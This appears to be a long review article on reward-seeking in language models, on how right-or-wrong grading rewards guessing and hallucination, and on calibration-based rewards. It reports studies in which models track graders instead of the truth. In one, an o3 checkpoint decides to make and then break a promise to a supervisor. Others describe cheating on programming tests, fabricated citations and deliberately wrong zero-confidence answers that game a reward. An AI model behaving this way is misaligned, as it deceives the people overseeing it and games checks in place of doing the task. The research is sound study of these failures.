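| | Aims at the truth | Aims at approval | Bundle of habits |
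|---|---|---|---|
| Key is right | Best guess at the birth date | Best guess at the birth date | Usual answer, usually the same date |
| Key is wrong, and the model can tell | Birth date | Baptism date | Usual answer, whatever the key says |
| Key is wrong, and the model can't tell | Birth date | Birth date | Usual answer |
| No grader, and the model can tell | Best guess at the birth date | Unclear | Usual answer, good where the old cues still work |

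The "unclear" in the last row reflects a gap in the theory. Højmark and colleagues point out that without a grader, the approval a reward-seeker was tracking is undefined. The model might stop recalling dates carefully. But *Physics of RL* allows, in a reply to a reader, that it might also behave well if it asks itself what a good grader would reward and acts on the answer. A reward-seeker may also be wrong about whether anyone is grading it.

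The table describes the models when they first encounter the faulty key. If training continues on that key, the truth-aiming model keeps losing points, and the updates push it towards baptism dates. The updates could weaken its aim, so that it gives dates it has reason to think false. Or they could leave the aim alone and change its information, so that it comes to treat the baptism date as the birthday. Both changes would produce the same score, but only the first would teach the model to put the key before the truth. The model that is a bundle of habits would just acquire another one.

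### Teaching a model opposite things about its grader

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tried to tell such models apart by changing what a model believes about its grader and seeing whether its behaviour changes to match. They trained the belief into the model's weights because a capable model might disbelieve a statement of the grader's preference in the prompt, or recognise a test and act on what it thinks the testers want to see.

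For each belief, a language model wrote about 4,600 documents set in a world where the belief was true, including news articles, internal memos and academic papers. In one transcript of a company meeting, using double quotation marks in code is a commitment ordered by the company's leaders. The documents describe only what people or graders prefer, never how AI systems respond, because a model could otherwise imitate the AI behaviour it had read about.

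Early attempts taught the models about one party at a time, and this failed. A model that learned that the grader liked a certain style might conclude that users liked it too, and then adopt it for their sake. The researchers therefore set two parties against each other. One copy of the model learned that the grader prefers single quotation marks and users prefer double ones, and another copy learned the reverse. The measure is the difference between the copies:

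gap = (rate of single quotes when the grader prefers them) − (rate of single quotes when users prefer them)

The gap is positive for a model that follows the grader, negative for one that follows users, and zero for one that ignores both, whatever its usual style. For most comparisons, the researchers first converted the rates to log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance that something happens to the chance that it doesn't. This keeps the measure sensitive when a rate is already close to 0% or 100%.

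They first tested the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights. They had trained one version to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. On the three other sets of tasks, it did so for the grader and leadership versions, but the user version slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attributed this to weak training of that version, since the original model already favoured the grader.

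The main experiment used four checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from early to late in a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3. The run aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The experiment covered three choices of coding style and four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional EU law. Combining the three style choices, the six possible pairs of parties and the two directions the beliefs could point gave 36 separately trained copies of each checkpoint. The researchers ran the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

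Averaged over all the tasks, the gap in favour of the grader grew between the early and late checkpoints, whether the grader was compared with users, leadership or the law. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, so the later checkpoints hadn't simply become more responsive to every party. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two, and the researchers can't explain the difference.

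Coding style is harmless, so they also tested honesty. In one task, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then finds it needs the tool to finish the job. One copy of each checkpoint learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other learned the opposite. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise over about 300 trials.

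| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke its promise at a rate close to 87% before reading any of the documents, so most of the gap comes from the other copy. That copy became honest after learning that the grader rewards honesty, even though its documents also said that the leadership preferred a finished task. Honesty that depends on a belief about the grader could disappear when the belief changes. In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalls that the leadership treats broken promises as a serious failure, considers how its responses are usually graded, and decides to make the promise and break it. A second task, which tempts the model to falsify a regulatory report, produced the same pattern.

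Højmark and colleagues also tested versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 that had learned to cheat when Redwood Research trained them on programming tasks. On one style choice, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version that cheats, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned the cheats these models had learned, so the training seems to have given them a broader tendency to satisfy graders.

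The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks. The researchers checked whether the late checkpoints had absorbed the documents better, or had reasoned for longer and so remembered them more often, and concluded that neither explains the results. They can't rule out every side effect of the extra training. The method also compares the influence of only the parties it includes, and some other influence, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models, could be stronger than any of them.

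*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after RLVR, and did not find the effect. Olmo may really be different, but Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training extensively before the method worked. They warn that a null result on a new model could mean either that the model isn't reward-seeking or that the set-up was poor.

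They also cite other signs that models reason about graders. Monitoring the internal activity of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 revealed traces of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, though neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. This effect is stronger evidence of a motive than written remarks about reward, which can just be a loose way of talking about doing well.

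### Why varied training may spread reward-seeking

Population geneticists describe how a gene spreads with an equation that depends on how common the gene is and how much advantage it gives. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies the same idea to language models. Let π be the share of a model's answers that show some behaviour, and let those answers score g standard deviations higher than the rest. Under the group-relative update, their average advantage is g(1 − π), and that of the other answers is −gπ. Each kind of answer also affects the weights in proportion to how often it occurs. Putting these together, the log-odds of the behaviour grow at a rate of

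2c · g · π(1 − π)

where c is a constant that depends on the training set-up. A behaviour found in 1% of answers therefore grows about 25 times more slowly, on this scale, than an equally profitable one found in half of them. The developers of Beam fitted the constant on a single run. They could then predict how behaviours would change during reinforcement learning more accurately than from the behaviours' initial frequency alone.

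Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* likewise emphasises "rich-get-richer" effects, in which a model's starting tendencies shape what training reinforces. *Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* found that the success rates of different reasoning patterns stay fairly stable during training, and that models improve largely by using the more successful patterns more often. If looking for the grader's likely preference is one of those patterns, training should make the model do it more often whenever it increases reward.

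But its advantage may not last. *Physics of RL* divides a model's answers into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that don't. If the former earn a on average and the latter earn b, the expected reward is

πa + (1 − π)b

and the pressure on π is proportional to π(1 − π)(a − b). Suppose reasoning about the grader earns 0.6 and appears in 1% of answers, while ordinary answers earn 0.3. Almost all the practice goes to ordinary answering. If that improves quickly enough, b catches up with a while π is still small. The pressure then vanishes, and reward-seeking stays rare. On a single type of task, then, reward-seeking wins only if it starts with an advantage that ordinary skill is slow to close, or if the model gets better at it very fast.

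Training on more types of task can favor reward-seeking. Knowing how to recall birthdays is little help with writing code or translating a letter, so a model has to learn many of its ordinary skills separately. The habit of working out what the grader will reward could carry over to all of these tasks, so every type of task would help strengthen it. If a developer divides the same 10,000 training questions evenly among 100 subjects instead of one, a skill specific to one subject gets practice on 100 questions, while a strategy that works in every subject still gets practice on all 10,000. In the post's simulations, reward-seeking takes over once the number of task types passes a critical value. That value is higher when reward-seeking is rarer at the start, and the relationship is close to a straight line when both are plotted on logarithmic scales.

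These results depend on the assumptions that reward-seeking initially earns more reward on average and that it transfers between tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do. The post's author also assumes that ordinary improvement at a task doesn't help a model that reasons about reward, but calls this assumption probably quite unrealistic. There is some evidence for transfer. Yudelson and Ivanov found that models trained on coding tasks with exploitable tests later cheated in structurally different environments, though a model can carry over a habit of cheating without reasoning about reward.

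*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers tested it on several training set-ups. They hope such measurements will give people a shared way to test what have so far been mostly qualitative arguments about how traits spread.

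Even if varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, reward-seeking is only one such strategy. A reader of *Physics of RL* gave arithmetic as an example of a skill that generalises well without being reward-seeking. Checking a date against a second source and noticing that a memory is vague could be others, and variety should favour these too. Where graders are accurate, trying to find the truth earns about as much reward as trying to please them, and it doesn't require working out who is grading. Reward-seeking has a clear advantage only on questions where graders reward something other than the truth. It would therefore be most likely to develop in varied training with many slightly faulty graders, because the model could learn one habit of pleasing the grader instead of a different habit for each fault.

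### What "accuracy incentive" can mean

An accuracy incentive is thus a property of a reward scheme and describes what training under the scheme tends to make more common. It doesn't imply that the trained model has its own reason to be accurate. If training has given a model good habits of recall, or an aim of giving true dates, the model can be accurate without expecting to gain anything by it, although the argument about stakes assumed that a source needs such a reason.

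A reward-seeker has an incentive in the ordinary sense, and it is the model that most resembles a person with something at stake. Like the genealogist, it can act on its incentive in unfamiliar cases by working out what a new grader is likely to reward. But its incentive is to satisfy the grader, so it gives true answers only as far as it expects the grader to reward them. Similarly, a genealogist who checks the register only to keep her clients has no reason to check it for a client who will never find out whether she did.

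## Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) usually gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, so "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer. If a model has a 30% chance of guessing each obscure birth date correctly, guessing on 100 of them scores 30 points on average, while abstaining scores 0, because the roughly 70 wrong guesses carry no penalty.

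Guessing would raise the model's expected score even if it had no information about the person, since a date picked at random is occasionally right. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining never gives the best expected score under binary grading, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. One of the possible answers is correct, so the test-taker must think at least one of them has some chance of being correct. Giving that answer has a positive expected score, while abstaining has an expected score of zero. The only exceptions are questions whose correct answer is "I don't know", which a few tests include.

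The group-relative update turns this difference in score into a change in behaviour. Suppose a model answers one question ten times, giving the correct date twice, a wrong date four times and "I don't know" four times. The average reward is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so each correct date gets an advantage of +2.0 and every other reply gets −0.5. The six replies that gave a date have an average advantage of +0.33, so the update makes the model more likely to offer a date and less likely to abstain, even though most of the dates were wrong. If none of the dates had been right, every advantage would have been zero. The model therefore learns to guess from questions where guesses sometimes succeed, but the habit can spread to questions where they never do.

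### Why pretraining already produces false answers

Even a pretrained model, whose answers have never been graded, makes up birth dates. So in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the preprint that preceded their *Nature* paper, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain hallucination in two parts. Pretraining produces the errors, and the later stages fail to remove them because of how developers score their models. In one example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

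The first part of the argument compares writing a valid answer with recognising one. Imagine a pile of statements about birthdays. Half are true statements from the training text and half are false ones chosen at random. The task is to label each statement valid or invalid. Any language model can do this after a fashion, if we label a statement valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a cut-off of 1 divided by the number of possible false statements. Kalai and colleagues prove that

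error rate when generating ≥ 2 × (error rate when labelling) − (valid answers ÷ false answers) − δ

For a birthday there are 364 false answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know", so the middle term is only about 0.005. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the cut-off and those statements' share of the training text. If δ is zero and the model mislabels 20% of the pile, it must generate false dates at least 39% of the time.

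A model can mislabel a statement in two ways. If it labels a false date as valid, it has given that date a fairly high probability and will often generate it. If it labels a true date as invalid, it has given the truth too little probability, and a calibrated model has to put most of the missing probability on false dates. The factor of 2 arises because true and false statements each make up half of the statements being labelled, so either mistake counts half as much in labelling as in generation.

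Pretraining tends to keep δ small. If a model gave too much total probability to the statements above the cut-off, scaling down their probabilities would make it fit the text better, which is what training optimizes for. So the bound applies to ordinary pretrained models even if their training text contains no mistakes. Real text does contain mistakes, and models can also learn those.

The minimum rate of labelling errors depends on the subject. A model can learn to recognise correct spelling, but not the birthday of a person the training text never mentions. To estimate how often such people will come up, Kalai and colleagues use Alan Turing's idea that the chance of the next item in a sample being new is roughly the share of items so far that have appeared exactly once. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, about 20% of further birthday questions will concern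 people the text doesn't cover. The model has learned that a date usually follows such a question, but it has no basis for choosing one date over another.

This gives a lower bound that depends on the singleton rate, s, which is the share of training facts that appear exactly once. With N training examples, the error rate is, with at least 99% probability, no lower than

s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

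The correction for sample size can be large, but people usually leave it out and quote this result as "if 20% of birthdays appear once, expect at least 20% errors". If 20% appear once and the model is perfectly calibrated, the guaranteed minimum error rate is only about 8% with a million examples and 18% with 100 million. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated method whose error rate is close to the share of birthdays that appear once, so the bound can't be much higher than that share. Their analysis assumes that users ask about people in the same proportions as those people appear in the training text. They consider this unrealistic, and expect more errors when it fails.

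The singleton rate explains why models seldom get Einstein's birthday or a country's capital wrong, but not why they invent books and articles, since most publications appear in many places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network is a worse way of storing titles than a database. Some other errors also stem more from the form of the model than from missing facts. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in all ten trials, probably because it processes text in chunks of several letters. DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, spelled out the word and counted correctly.

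### Whether hallucination is inevitable

The bound applies to calibrated models of text, and it is easy to build a program that isn't one and never hallucinates. A program that looks up answers to a fixed list of questions, does arithmetic and otherwise replies "I don't know" would meet that description, but it would be useless for most of what people want from a chatbot.

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, argue that hallucination is mathematically inevitable for every language model. They list all possible models and inputs, then define a "truth" that differs from the first model's output on the first input, the second model's output on the second input, and so on, so that every model is wrong about something. However, this construction counts "I don't know" as a wrong output, so it proves that no model can answer everything correctly, but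 not that a model has to bluff. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post that accompanied the preprint, rejects inevitability because a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

The two positions differ less than they appear to. Mohsin and colleagues list four sources of hallucination, including benchmarks that reward confident fabrication over admitting uncertainty.

### How leaderboards favour models that guess

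If a model can abstain, post-training could in principle teach it to do so whenever it would otherwise invent an answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks, the standard test sets developers use to compare models, discourage this. If two models have the same knowledge, but one abstains when unsure and the other always guesses, the one that guesses will score higher on any benchmark with binary grading. A developer who finds a way to replace errors with abstentions will usually lose a few correct guesses too, so the improved model gets a lower score.

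"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviews ten tests from four prominent leaderboards to find out how common right-or-wrong grading is. Nine give no credit for "I don't know". These nine include multiple-choice science questions, competition mathematics, programming tasks and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real users on a scale of 1 to 10. Its instructions give 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user in a meaningful way, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply that may contain hallucinations. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a partly invented answer.

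On SimpleQA, o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini but made far more errors. Kalai and colleagues also ran both models with an added instruction to make their best guess, because only correct answers would earn credit.

| Model | Instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini | Guess if unsure | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
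| GPT-5-mini | Guess if unsure | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

With the instruction, GPT-5-mini is slightly more accurate than o4-mini, so it was less accurate without the instruction because it guessed less often, not because it had less knowledge. The instruction led it to answer an additional 62% or so of the test questions, which raised its accuracy by 5.8 percentage points and its error rate by 55.9. Roughly one in ten of the extra answers was right, so GPT-5-mini had mostly abstained on questions it would have gotten wrong.

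Deducting even a tenth of a point for each wrong answer would reverse the original ranking, so GPT-5-mini would rank higher without the instruction too.

### Telling the model how errors count

An error penalty, λ, subtracts points for a wrong answer, while abstaining still scores zero. If the model's chance of being right is p = 0.3, a guess earns 0.3 − 0.7λ points on average. That is −0.4 with a penalty of 1 and −6 with a penalty of 9, so in both cases the model should abstain on the whole batch of birth dates.

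Several national exams penalize wrong answers or have done so in the past. Kalai and colleagues point out that students taking these exams know the penalty in advance. If a benchmark keeps its penalty secret, a model has no basis for adjusting its caution, and its score depends partly on whether its usual behavior happens to suit the hidden rule. They propose "open rubrics", which state the scoring rule alongside each question. A single model could then do well at every penalty, by guessing when errors lose no points and holding back when they lose many.

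For the *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues tested the idea in February 2026 on four leading models of the time: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They gave each model all 4,326 SimpleQA questions under wrong-answer penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. Under these penalties, answering is worthwhile when the chance of being right is above 0%, 50%, 75% and 90%, respectively. The prompts expressed each penalty as an equivalent reward for abstaining, such as 75% credit instead of a penalty of 3.

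The researchers also tested a simple way to reduce hallucinations. The model answers the question twice, independently, then judges whether the two answers agree. It gives the first answer if they agree and abstains otherwise. When the rubric stated that errors carried no penalty, abstaining had no advantage, so the model instead chose the better of its two answers. The table shows the average score per question before and after adding this check.

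| Model | Rule not stated, λ = 0 | Rule not stated, λ = 1 | Rule stated, λ = 0 | Rule stated, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

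The check worsens every model's result in the first column, which measures ordinary accuracy, but improves it in the other three. A developer who looks only at accuracy would therefore drop a method that greatly reduces errors. The gain in the third column is less impressive than it seems, though, because it comes from a version of the check that never abstains.

Stating the rule helped even without the check. At a penalty of 1, Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. The models also abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not nearly enough, and they were still much too confident about how often they were right. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores without the check, so each would have done better by replying "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions.

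Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that open rubrics have a practical weakness, because people who ask a chatbot for the date of an event hardly ever say how sure it should be before answering. A model that avoids guessing only when someone states the penalty for a wrong answer would still guess in most conversations.

### Results on a benchmark that penalises errors

Since the preprint came out, a test that penalizes errors has gained some prominence. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, introduced 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software engineering. The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which amounts to a penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer. When the test launched in November 2025, the best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8,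 and only two others scored above zero.

Scores have since risen a great deal. Claude Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which in October 2026 dropped the questions that had become too easy. Its score is 67 and its accuracy is 79%, which implies that it gets about 12% of the questions wrong. Artificial Analysis also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of a model's non-correct responses that are wrong answers rather than abstentions or partial answers. Fable 5.2's rate is more than half, while Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rate, 4%. So by late 2026 some leading models abstain on nearly every question they can't answer correctly, but the model with the best overall score still guesses on more than half of the questions it can't answer correctly.

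With a penalty of 1, one extra right answer offsets one extra wrong one. Artificial Analysis (2026) found this trade when it compared two earlier models on the original test. Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 67.2% and a hallucination rate of 72.6%, against 65.4% and 63.6% for Claude Fable 5. Fable 5.1 gave about 1.8 percentage points more right answers and 1.8 points more wrong ones, so the two models had the same score. With a penalty of 3, the same answers would have put Claude Fable 5 ahead. With a penalty of 9, Fable 5.2's current answers would score about −29, although it might well abstain more if it were told about the penalty.

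The hallucination rate is no better as a sole target, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. On the original version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* test, a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, at 1%.

The benchmark is also part of the company's Intelligence Index, a general ranking that combines several tests into one number. According to *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns From Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks*, version 4.0 of the index added AA-Omniscience and removed MMLU-Pro, one of the nine tests that gave no credit for abstaining. But a single test has limited weight in the index. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reported that Claude Opus 5 topped the index with a hallucination rate of 50%, which had risen because the model answered more often when it was uncertain.

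### Do evaluations cause hallucination?

The researchers behind the theory describe its causal claim differently. In its post, OpenAI writes that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations" but encourage guessing. Vempala, a co-author of the preprint, goes further in the talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate* and argues that post-training encourages hallucination by penalising "I don't know" as much as an error. The weaker claim is about developers, who choose data, methods and finished models with leaderboard scores in mind, whereas Vempala argues that the training signal itself has an effect, which means it could discourage abstention even without leaderboards.

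The open-rubric experiment doesn't test either claim, since nobody trained a model on different scores. It shows that scoring by accuracy would discourage a developer from adopting one particular fix. This is a reason to expect the leaderboard effect, but the experiment didn't measure that effect.

Comparisons between companies suggest that the effect is real but that developers can resist it. When AA-Omniscience first appeared, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that Anthropic's models led mainly because they hallucinated less, while OpenAI's and xAI's models owed their positions to higher accuracy. All three companies faced the same public leaderboards. OpenAI's own o4-mini and GPT-5-mini also differ greatly in how often they abstain. These differences would be hard to explain if leaderboards alone determined how much models guess.

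Kalai and colleagues name incentive and ability as joint causes but don't separate them empirically. Naboulsi (2026) tried to do so in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, putting 900 questions about law, medicine and computing-related science to twelve downloadable checkpoints, from pretrained models through successive stages of post-training. The estimated share of responses with at least one invented citation rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% at the end.

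Most of the rise had happened by the end of supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model imitates example answers and receives no reward, so it supports Vempala's version less strongly than it appears to. The odds of a fabrication were 10 times the pretrained level after that stage and 17 times after training on preferences, and the last stage did not raise them further. Imitation could teach a model to bluff if the examples always supply an answer, but this wouldn't be an effect of grading.

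Naboulsi also varied the prompt. Asking for citations raised the post-trained models' fabrication rate from 34% to 74%, while asking only for a longer answer raised it to 45%. A grader that counts sources without checking them would score answers with more citations higher, so the result fits with models having learned to make their answers look well supported. The models may also just be following instructions, producing references when asked even if they have none.

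One prediction might have distinguished between these explanations. Some of the questions had real but obscure sources. Naboulsi expected post-training to increase fabrication most on these, because a model would be unlikely to remember the sources and so would have the most incentive to invent something. It didn't, either in the original analysis or after adding three more checkpoints. Naboulsi concludes that fake citations are possibly reward hacking, but that proving it would require changing the reward during training and checking whether the fabrications change with it.

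*KARL* (2026) compared several rewards on short factual questions and found that binary ones improve accuracy but "entirely suppress abstention", which leads to many hallucinations. This is good evidence that a right-or-wrong training reward can stop a model from saying "I don't know". No one has measured how much of the guessing in released models comes from such rewards and how much comes from imitation or from developers' attention to leaderboards.

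## Scoring rules that reward honest confidence

A grader can also compute the reward from both the outcome and the model's stated confidence, q. The formula should give a model that gets birth dates right three times in ten its highest average reward when it says "30%".

Some plausible scoring formulas don't reward honest confidence. Suppose a model that reports confidence q earns q points for a right answer and 1 − q for a wrong one. If its probability p of being right is 0.3, its expected reward is 0.3q + 0.7(1 − q), or 0.7 − 0.4q. This is highest at q = 0, so the model should report 0% confidence. For any p above 0.5, it should report 100%. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, describe a similar "linear score" for forecasts of continuous quantities, which rewards forecasters for exaggerating the probability of the most likely values.

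A scoring rule is proper if no stated confidence has a better expected score than the true probability. It is strictly proper if every other confidence has a worse one. The Brier score is strictly proper. Its penalty is (1 − q)² for a right answer and q² for a wrong one, so the expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The stated confidence q doesn't affect p(1 − p), and (q − p)² is smallest when q = p. The two terms add up to the Brier scores in the earlier table: 0.21 for model B, which stated 30%, and 0.57 for model A, which stated 90%.

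Glenn Brier proposed this score in 1950, in a journal for weather forecasters. The logarithmic score, which goes back at least to I. J. Good in 1952, gives ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. The spherical score gives q/√(q² + (1 − q)²) for a right answer and (1 − q)/√(q² + (1 − q)²) for a wrong one. Both are also strictly proper. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) points out that researchers sometimes treat such scores as rewards and sometimes as penalties. Reinforcement learning maximises reward, so the Brier penalty enters the reward with a minus sign.

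The Brier and logarithmic rules differ most at extreme confidence levels. A wrong answer at 99% confidence scores −0.98 under the Brier rule and −4.6 under the logarithmic rule. At 99.99% confidence, the Brier score is still just above −1, while the logarithmic score drops to −9.2 and has no lower limit.

Leonard Savage gave a general recipe for proper rules in 1971, and Gneiting and Raftery supply a rigorous version. The recipe starts with any curve over the range from p = 0 to p = 1 that bends upwards throughout. When the model states q, the rewards are set by the straight line that touches the curve at q. The line's height at 1 is the reward for a right answer, and its height at 0 is the reward for a wrong one. The expected reward is the line's height at the true p. Since the line lies below the curve everywhere except at q, the model does best by stating q = p, and its expected reward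 is then the curve's height at p.

### Answering wrongly on purpose

A proper scoring rule gives a model the best expected score for reporting its true confidence in a given answer, but the model also chooses the answer. If the Brier penalty is the whole reward, a best guess at a birth date with honestly stated confidence earns −0.21 on average. Answering "30 February" with zero confidence loses nothing, because the answer is certain to be wrong and the stated confidence reflects that. The reward therefore favours answers whose correctness the model can predict, including deliberately wrong ones.

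Damani and colleagues saw this happen when they took a model they had already trained for accuracy and continued its training with the Brier penalty as the only reward. The model began to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, and both its accuracy and its calibration error fell to zero.

Their remedy, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), adds a point for a correct answer. Writing c = 1 for a correct answer and c = 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

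c − (q − c)²

The expected reward is p minus the expected Brier penalty:

p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)²

For any answer, the expected reward is highest at q = p, where it equals p². Since p² rises with p, the model earns most by giving the answer it is most likely to get right. The reward therefore encourages both honest confidence and the best available answer. An honest 30% on the birth dates earns 0.09 per question on average, while a claim of 90% earns −0.27. The deliberate error still earns 0, which is now less than an honest attempt earns.

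The curve p² also rewards a model for distinguishing answers that are likely to be right from those that are likely to be wrong. Model C in the earlier table, which gave 90% confidence to 20 dates and 15% to the other 80, would earn 0.18 per question. Model B, which gave 30% to every date, would earn 0.09 with the same number of right answers.

The Brier penalty also lets the model learn from questions that teach it nothing under right-or-wrong grading, such as those on which it gives the same wrong date every time. Under RLCR, a wrong date earns −0.81 at 90% confidence and −0.09 at 30%, so the update favours the more cautious answers. When the date is right, the update favours higher confidence. If the model can't tell which people's dates it has right, the two effects balance at 30% confidence, the share it gets right.

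Replacing the Brier penalty with the logarithmic score breaks the scheme. An honest best guess then earns

0.3 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.7 ln 0.7 ≈ −0.31

whereas a deliberate error with zero confidence earns 0. Doubling the Brier penalty causes the same problem. The table gives the expected reward for an honest best guess, and in all three columns a deliberate error earns 0.

| Chance of being right | Correctness − Brier (RLCR) | Correctness − 2 × Brier | Correctness + log score |
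|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 70% | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

Damani and colleagues prove that, under any proper scoring rule with bounded penalties, a large enough reward for correct answers removes the incentive to answer wrongly on purpose. No reward is large enough under the logarithmic score, because a guess that is sufficiently unlikely to be right always scores worse on average than a deliberate error.

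### Results from training with RLCR

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs. The researchers removed one of the two essential paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the remaining text often didn't justify a confident answer.

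The researchers compared RLCR with the pretrained model and with ordinary RLVR. They also trained a second model of the same size to predict whether the RLVR model's answers were right. They tested all of these on HotpotQA and on six other question sets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on other tests | Calibration error on other tests |
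|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLVR with separate predictor | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The RLVR-trained model's calibration errors, 0.37 and 0.46, match the shares of questions it got wrong. A model would get these figures by claiming near-certainty on every question, and the researchers' charts show almost all of its confidence between 90% and 100%. RLVR reduced the calibration error on HotpotQA, but only because the model's accuracy rose closer to its confidence. On the other tests, where accuracy barely changed, calibration got worse. Similarly, after training on 15,000 mathematics problems, the calibration error on unrelated tests rose from 0.45 to 0.49 under RLVR and fell to 0.25 under RLCR.

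RLVR harms calibration less consistently than RLCR improves it. Damani and colleagues repeated the HotpotQA experiment with two other models. On the unrelated tests, OLMo-2's calibration error stayed at 0.48 after RLVR, and Qwen3-8B's rose only from 0.28 to 0.29. RLCR reduced these errors to 0.20 and 0.17.

The way the researchers asked for confidence also affected calibration. The RLCR model analyzed its own uncertainty in writing before giving a number, while the RLVR model gave only the number. When the researchers had the RLVR model write an analysis first, its calibration error on the unrelated tests fell from 0.46 to 0.39, about the same as the pretrained model's. The RLCR model had an error of 0.26 without any analysis. The reward therefore accounts for most of RLCR's advantage, although writing an analysis helps.

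A model can have a low calibration error even when its confidence is as uninformative as model B's. On HotpotQA, the RLCR model's Brier score was 0.21. A model with the same accuracy that stated 62% on every question would have scored 0.24, only slightly worse. A better sign that the RLCR model's confidence was informative is that a randomly chosen right answer would have higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 69% of the time. For the RLVR model, the figure was 50%, no better than chance.

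When the researchers sampled several answers to a question and took a vote, weighting each vote by the model's stated confidence in that answer gave better accuracy than counting the votes equally. But the model's average calibration error on unfamiliar tests was still large, at 0.21, and it sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

### When models game the confidence score

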